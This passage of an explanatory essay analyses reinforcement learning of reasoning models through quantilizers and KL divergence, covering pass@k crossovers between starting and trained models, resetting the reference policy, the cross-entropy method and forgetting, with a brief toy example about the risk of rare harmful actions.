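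The model unrealistically assumes that the AI draws each action independently with fixed probabilities, that no one supervises it, and that an attack always succeeds. Most importantly, it also assumes that training for ability is a perfect filter that keeps successful plans and changes nothing else. Finding one successful plan by sampling would take about 10⁴² attempts, so no real training could work this way. A real system would more likely improve gradually, adding sound bricks increasingly often, without ever trying an act with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The model is closer to a planner that searches directly for any plan that works.

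Gradual improvement means replacing the reference with a better one. Suppose the reference is a skilled builder who adds a sound brick 99% of the time and a wobbly one otherwise, with the same tiny chance of killing someone. This builder finishes 47% of 75-brick towers, and the chance that a finished plan includes a killing is about 10⁻¹⁸. With this reference, a killing makes each later step only 1% more likely to succeed, so the risk still grows exponentially with task length but takes about 4,100 steps to reach one half.

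Limiting how often the agent reaches each state also works only with the better reference, the skilled builder. If the agent may reach no state more than a million times as often as the original reference does, the chance of a killing in 75 steps stays below 10⁻¹². But the limit also applies to the finished tower, so the chance of finishing it can be no more than about 10⁻³⁶. With the skilled builder as the reference, the agent can still finish about 94% of towers when it may reach no state more than twice as often as the builder does.

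## Reasoning models and references that move during training

In the tower example, a killing became far less likely when a skilled builder replaced the original reference. Engineers who train reasoning models can make many such replacements in a row. These models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and are trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as competition mathematics or code that has to pass tests. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

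### Success rates as tail probabilities

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the tail probability of a correct answer is the starting model's success rate. If the starting model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a correct answer counts as −log₂ 0.001 ≈ 10 bits, and a trained model that nearly always solves the problem averages almost 10 bits.

KL divergence gives the same figure if training changes the model no more than necessary. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that the smallest change that guarantees success keeps the starting model's correct answers in their original proportions and discards the rest. Each correct answer then becomes 1,000 times more likely, and the divergence is 10 bits, or 6.9 nats. As with the plans that finish the tower, the result is a quantilizer with q equal to the starting model's success rate.

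A single success in 1,000 tries gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, or 15.3 to 7.5 bits. If the starting model never succeeds in 1,000 tries, we get only a lower bound on the number of bits. A success rate above 0.3% would have produced at least one success 95% of the time, so a correct answer is worth at least 8.4 bits, and infinitely many if the true rate is zero.

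A rate of exactly zero is possible because researchers often discard the least likely tokens when they sample, even though the language model itself gives every sequence of tokens some probability. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability at each step. A solution that needs a discarded token then has probability zero. The reference is therefore the starting model together with its sampling settings.

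### Starting models that overtake trained ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. The usual evidence is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over problems. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore has a 0.1% chance of solving the problem in one attempt and a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts.

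Suppose a starting model solves each of two problems on 1% of attempts, and training raises the rate to 100% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. The trained model solves half the problems however many attempts it gets. The starting model's chance of solving a given problem at least once is 1% with one attempt, overtakes the trained model's 50% average at 69 attempts and reaches 92% at 256.

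Yue and colleagues repeatedly found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their starting models with one attempt at each problem, but that the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion on six mathematics benchmarks, and also tested models for coding and visual reasoning. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, they read the starting model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved. At least one attempt contained correct reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that the starting model's abilities set the limit for the trained one.

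That conclusion depends on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Pass@256 mostly counts problems that the model has at least about a 1 in 256 chance of solving on each attempt, which is equivalent to 8 bits or fewer. A 20-bit problem is one the model solves about once in a million attempts. If training makes such a problem routine, it has added an ability when we allow 256 attempts, but has only made an existing ability more reliable when we allow several million. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would include a correct solution given astronomically many attempts.

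The best-known counter-evidence from 2025 comes from ProRL, a recipe by Liu and colleagues for longer training on more varied tasks. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL kept extending what a model could solve in some difficult coding tasks and in unfamiliar tasks, but its gains levelled off in others.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether chance could explain the crossovers. For four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had used, the starting model again overtook the trained model, after 25 to 74 attempts. Only one of these crossovers was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.

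Limits on answer length also distort the comparison, because unfinished answers count as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one starting model failed to finish 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for a model trained from it. This pair did not cross at that limit. It crossed at 16,000 tokens, though not significantly by Yang's stricter test, and significantly at 32,000.

Yang then tested models on 1,060 competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, one of them ProRL's, fell significantly behind their starting model. ProRL's model solved 72% of problems with one attempt, compared with 60% for the starting model, but was 2.1 percentage points behind with 128 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no significant loss.

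In a further experiment, Yang trained small models and tested them on 3,000 problems with up to 4,096 attempts. The models from all four reinforcement learning runs fell behind the starting model after roughly 200 attempts and ended up solving 10 to 17 fewer problems. A model trained to imitate written solutions ended up solving 24 more than the starting model. Only one of the four crossovers passed the stricter test, and none of the final gaps was significant, so the losses are probably real but small.

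### Gains and losses on different problems

An average over problems can hide large changes in both directions. In Yang's tests, ProRL's starting model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts, so a correct answer to either was worth 3.2 bits. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

With 128 attempts at each problem, ProRL's model never solved a total of 33 problems that its starting model solved at least once, and it solved about 11 that the starting model never did. Yang attributes the whole deficit to those 33 problems because it disappears when they are removed. At 128 attempts it has to disappear, since removing every loss leaves only the gains. Some of the losses may also be due to chance. If both models solve a problem once in 128 attempts on average, each has a 37% chance of not solving it in any given 128 attempts.

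There is better evidence that some losses are real. In an earlier evaluation of ProRL's model, 13 of 22 lost problems remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts. The model tended to repeat one wrong answer. When Yang gave it the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to some of these problems, it reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that such losses conceal real gains. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes over a set of maths problems. The model became able to solve some problems it had previously failed in 256 attempts, but it became unable to solve a larger number. On two hard benchmarks, average accuracy on a single attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth pass and the last, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

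Their explanation is that most of the training went into problems the model could already solve. The model made eight attempts at each problem per pass. A problem with a success rate of one in eight is almost certain to be solved within 256 attempts, so more training on it can hardly raise pass@256. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. This is stronger evidence than the newly solved problems, because a problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 that went unsolved in 256 attempts has a 23% chance of being solved in the next 256 without any training.

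*Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a trillion-parameter model, found gains early in training and concentration later. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while the success rate for single attempts kept climbing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found only concentration. With 64 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, so the team cancelled a longer training run. The report notes that 30 problems is a small sample and that the team did not test ProRL's recipe.

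Two other results fit either view. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised pass@256 for several model families, but it first gave them a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond their limits, so some of the new ability may have come from the teacher. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports long periods of almost no success on programming tasks, followed by a sudden jump, and interprets this as the discovery of new procedures. Training could also produce the same pattern by finding one very rare success and then reinforcing it.

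Tasks with many steps give the clearest evidence that training can add new abilities. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found that models trained to use tools gained a wider lead as the number of attempts grew. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, also found trained agents ahead at every number of attempts they tried, provided each attempt allowed enough steps. With few steps, the lead shrank or reversed.

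The trained agents in this second study had mainly become better at recovering from errors, not at choosing individual steps in general. When they and the starting model faced the same situation, the trained agents chose the better next step in 46.8% of cases on a coding task and 42.8% in a simple grid game. Those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7% after the researchers inserted a mistake.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how likely the trained agents' behaviour was under the starting model. Single actions were almost as likely as the starting model's own, but the log ratio for a whole successful attempt averaged about 228, which in natural logarithms is a factor of 10⁹⁹. This ratio is for one exact wording of the reasoning and actions, whereas the tail probability adds up all the wordings that succeed, so the starting model's chance of success can be far higher than 10⁻⁹⁹.

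### Resetting the reference

Engineers who penalise divergence from a reference during training sometimes replace the reference along the way. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA on prolonged training, explains that the KL penalty could come to dominate the objective as training went on, leaving the model little room to improve. The engineers then made a recent copy of the model the new reference and cleared the optimiser's record of earlier updates. They did this when test scores fell or stopped rising, and they also report sudden jumps in divergence as a warning sign. In one case, coding scores recovered after a sharp drop. Because they reset the reference and the optimiser together, and sometimes changed the data or settings too, it is unclear how much the new reference helped. *Ring-Zero* instead replaced its reference every 400 steps in the first stage of training.

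A model has zero divergence from a copy of itself, so each reset returns the measured divergence to zero, but the model's divergence from the original does not change. The table shows a problem whose success rate rises tenfold in each of three phases, with a reset after each, assuming that training does not change the proportions among correct answers or among wrong ones.

| Success rate | Density ratio of correct answers to latest reference | Density ratio to original | KL from latest reference, in bits | KL from original, in bits |
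|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1% to 10% | 10 | 100 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 10% to 100% | 10 | 1,000 | 3.32 | 9.97 |

Density ratios multiply across phases, so a cap of 10 in each phase allows a ratio of 1,000 after three phases and 100 million after eight. Taylor's bound on hidden costs loosens by the same factors. The KL divergences in the three phases add up to only 3.55 bits, but the final model is 9.97 bits from the original. This is possible because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. An engineer who measured only from the latest reference would never see more than 3.32 bits.

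Each reset of the reference also weakens a KL penalty. If every phase reaches its optimum, each one multiplies an answer's probability by e^(score/β) before rescaling. After N phases the factor is e^(N × score/β), the same as after a single phase with a penalty of β/N. Both *Scaling Up RL* and *Ring-Zero* set β to 0.0001. If the penalty and the reward are on the same scale, the odds of a correct answer could rise by a factor of e^10,000 in one phase, so a penalty this small can steady the training but hardly limits the final policy.

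GRPO, the training method in most of these studies, also compares answers with a baseline that moves at every step. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer's credit is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in 16 is correct, it gets a credit of 3.9. If 15 are correct, each correct answer gets 0.26. If all succeed or all fail, every credit is zero.

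### Keeping the best and starting again

The cross-entropy method, an older search technique, replaces its reference distribution each round by fitting a new one to its highest-scoring samples. If the fit were exact and the scores noiseless, keeping the best tenth twice would be the same as running a 0.01-quantilizer on the original distribution, and twenty rounds would guarantee at least 66 bits of optimisation relative to that original.

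In practice the fitted distribution has a simple shape, which can stop the search early. Suppose solutions are numbers, larger numbers are better, and the method fits a bell curve, starting with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After one round of keeping the best tenth, the average is 1.76 and the standard deviation is 0.41. Each later round shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor, so the average never gets past 2.98, which is 9.4 bits of optimisation measured against the original curve. The curve keeps narrowing, and after twenty rounds its KL divergence from the original is about 31 bits, most of which comes from narrowing that doesn't improve the solutions.

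Noise causes a different problem because this method then optimises a quantile of the score, which is why it favoured courier B. Goschin and colleagues offer a variant called Proportional CE that effectively optimises the average, and they found that it can lead to better solutions.

*Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, 2011) presents a general framework for such searches. Information-geometric optimisation ranks solutions against the current distribution and shifts probability towards those that rank high. As in best-of-n, only the order of the scores matters. But a solution's rank can change as the distribution shifts, so one in the top 1% at the start may be average later, even though its score is the same.

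Akimoto and Ollivier (2012), in *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization*, show that the framework includes a version of the cross-entropy method as a special case. They prove that a chosen quantile of the score improves at each step if the step size is at most 1. In the bell curve example, the 90th percentile rises from 1.28 to 2.28 and then to 2.69. It keeps rising towards 2.98, so a search can improve steadily on its latest reference even when it has almost stalled.

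### Divergence and forgetting

Distance from the original model also matters because training on a new task can erase old skills. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their other abilities.

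KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in the language models' forgetting. In a smaller experiment, a network learned to tell odd digits from even ones, and the researchers tested whether it could still recognise clothing. There, the quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation, while changes in the network's weights explained only 34% to 58%.

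The small experiment also separates the effect of divergence from that of the training method. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so many ways of labelling were equally accurate. The researchers found the one closest to the starting network and trained another network to imitate it. That network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning protects old skills by staying close to the starting model.

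Shenfeld and colleagues support this explanation with a proof that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning finds the fully successful policy with the smallest divergence averaged over the trained model's answers. But their best predictor of forgetting is the divergence averaged over the starting model's answers, which is infinite for a trained model that never makes the starting model's mistakes. The choice mattered little in the small experiment, where the divergence used in the proof still explained 93% of the variation in forgetting.

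*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link in language models. Divergence accounted for 27% of the variation in lost performance (a correlation of 0.52), so a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. The paper estimated divergence from only 100 examples, which may have weakened the correlation. If the link holds, engineers who reset the reference should keep measuring divergence from the original model, because divergence from the latest copy does not reflect what the model forgot before the reset.

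### Training without a penalty

Many engineers now leave out the KL penalty, judging by the studies discussed here, though there is no reliable count. Yue and colleagues dropped it in their main training runs, Chen and colleagues set it to zero, and Shenfeld and colleagues also trained without it. *Scaling Up RL* cites arguments from four other projects for removing the penalty, on the grounds that models naturally move away from their starting point as they learn to reason at length. It keeps a small penalty because its own starting model could already reason at length.

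The evidence on what the penalty does is mixed. *Ring-Zero* kept it in the first stage of training and removed it in the second. In a first-stage test on a smaller model, with 104 billion parameters, the reward eventually collapsed without the penalty. Yue and colleagues found that adding a penalty left the single-attempt success rate about the same but made pass@128 much lower, the opposite of what one would expect from a term meant to keep the model close to its starting point. In Yang's experiments, making the penalty ten times weaker changed little.
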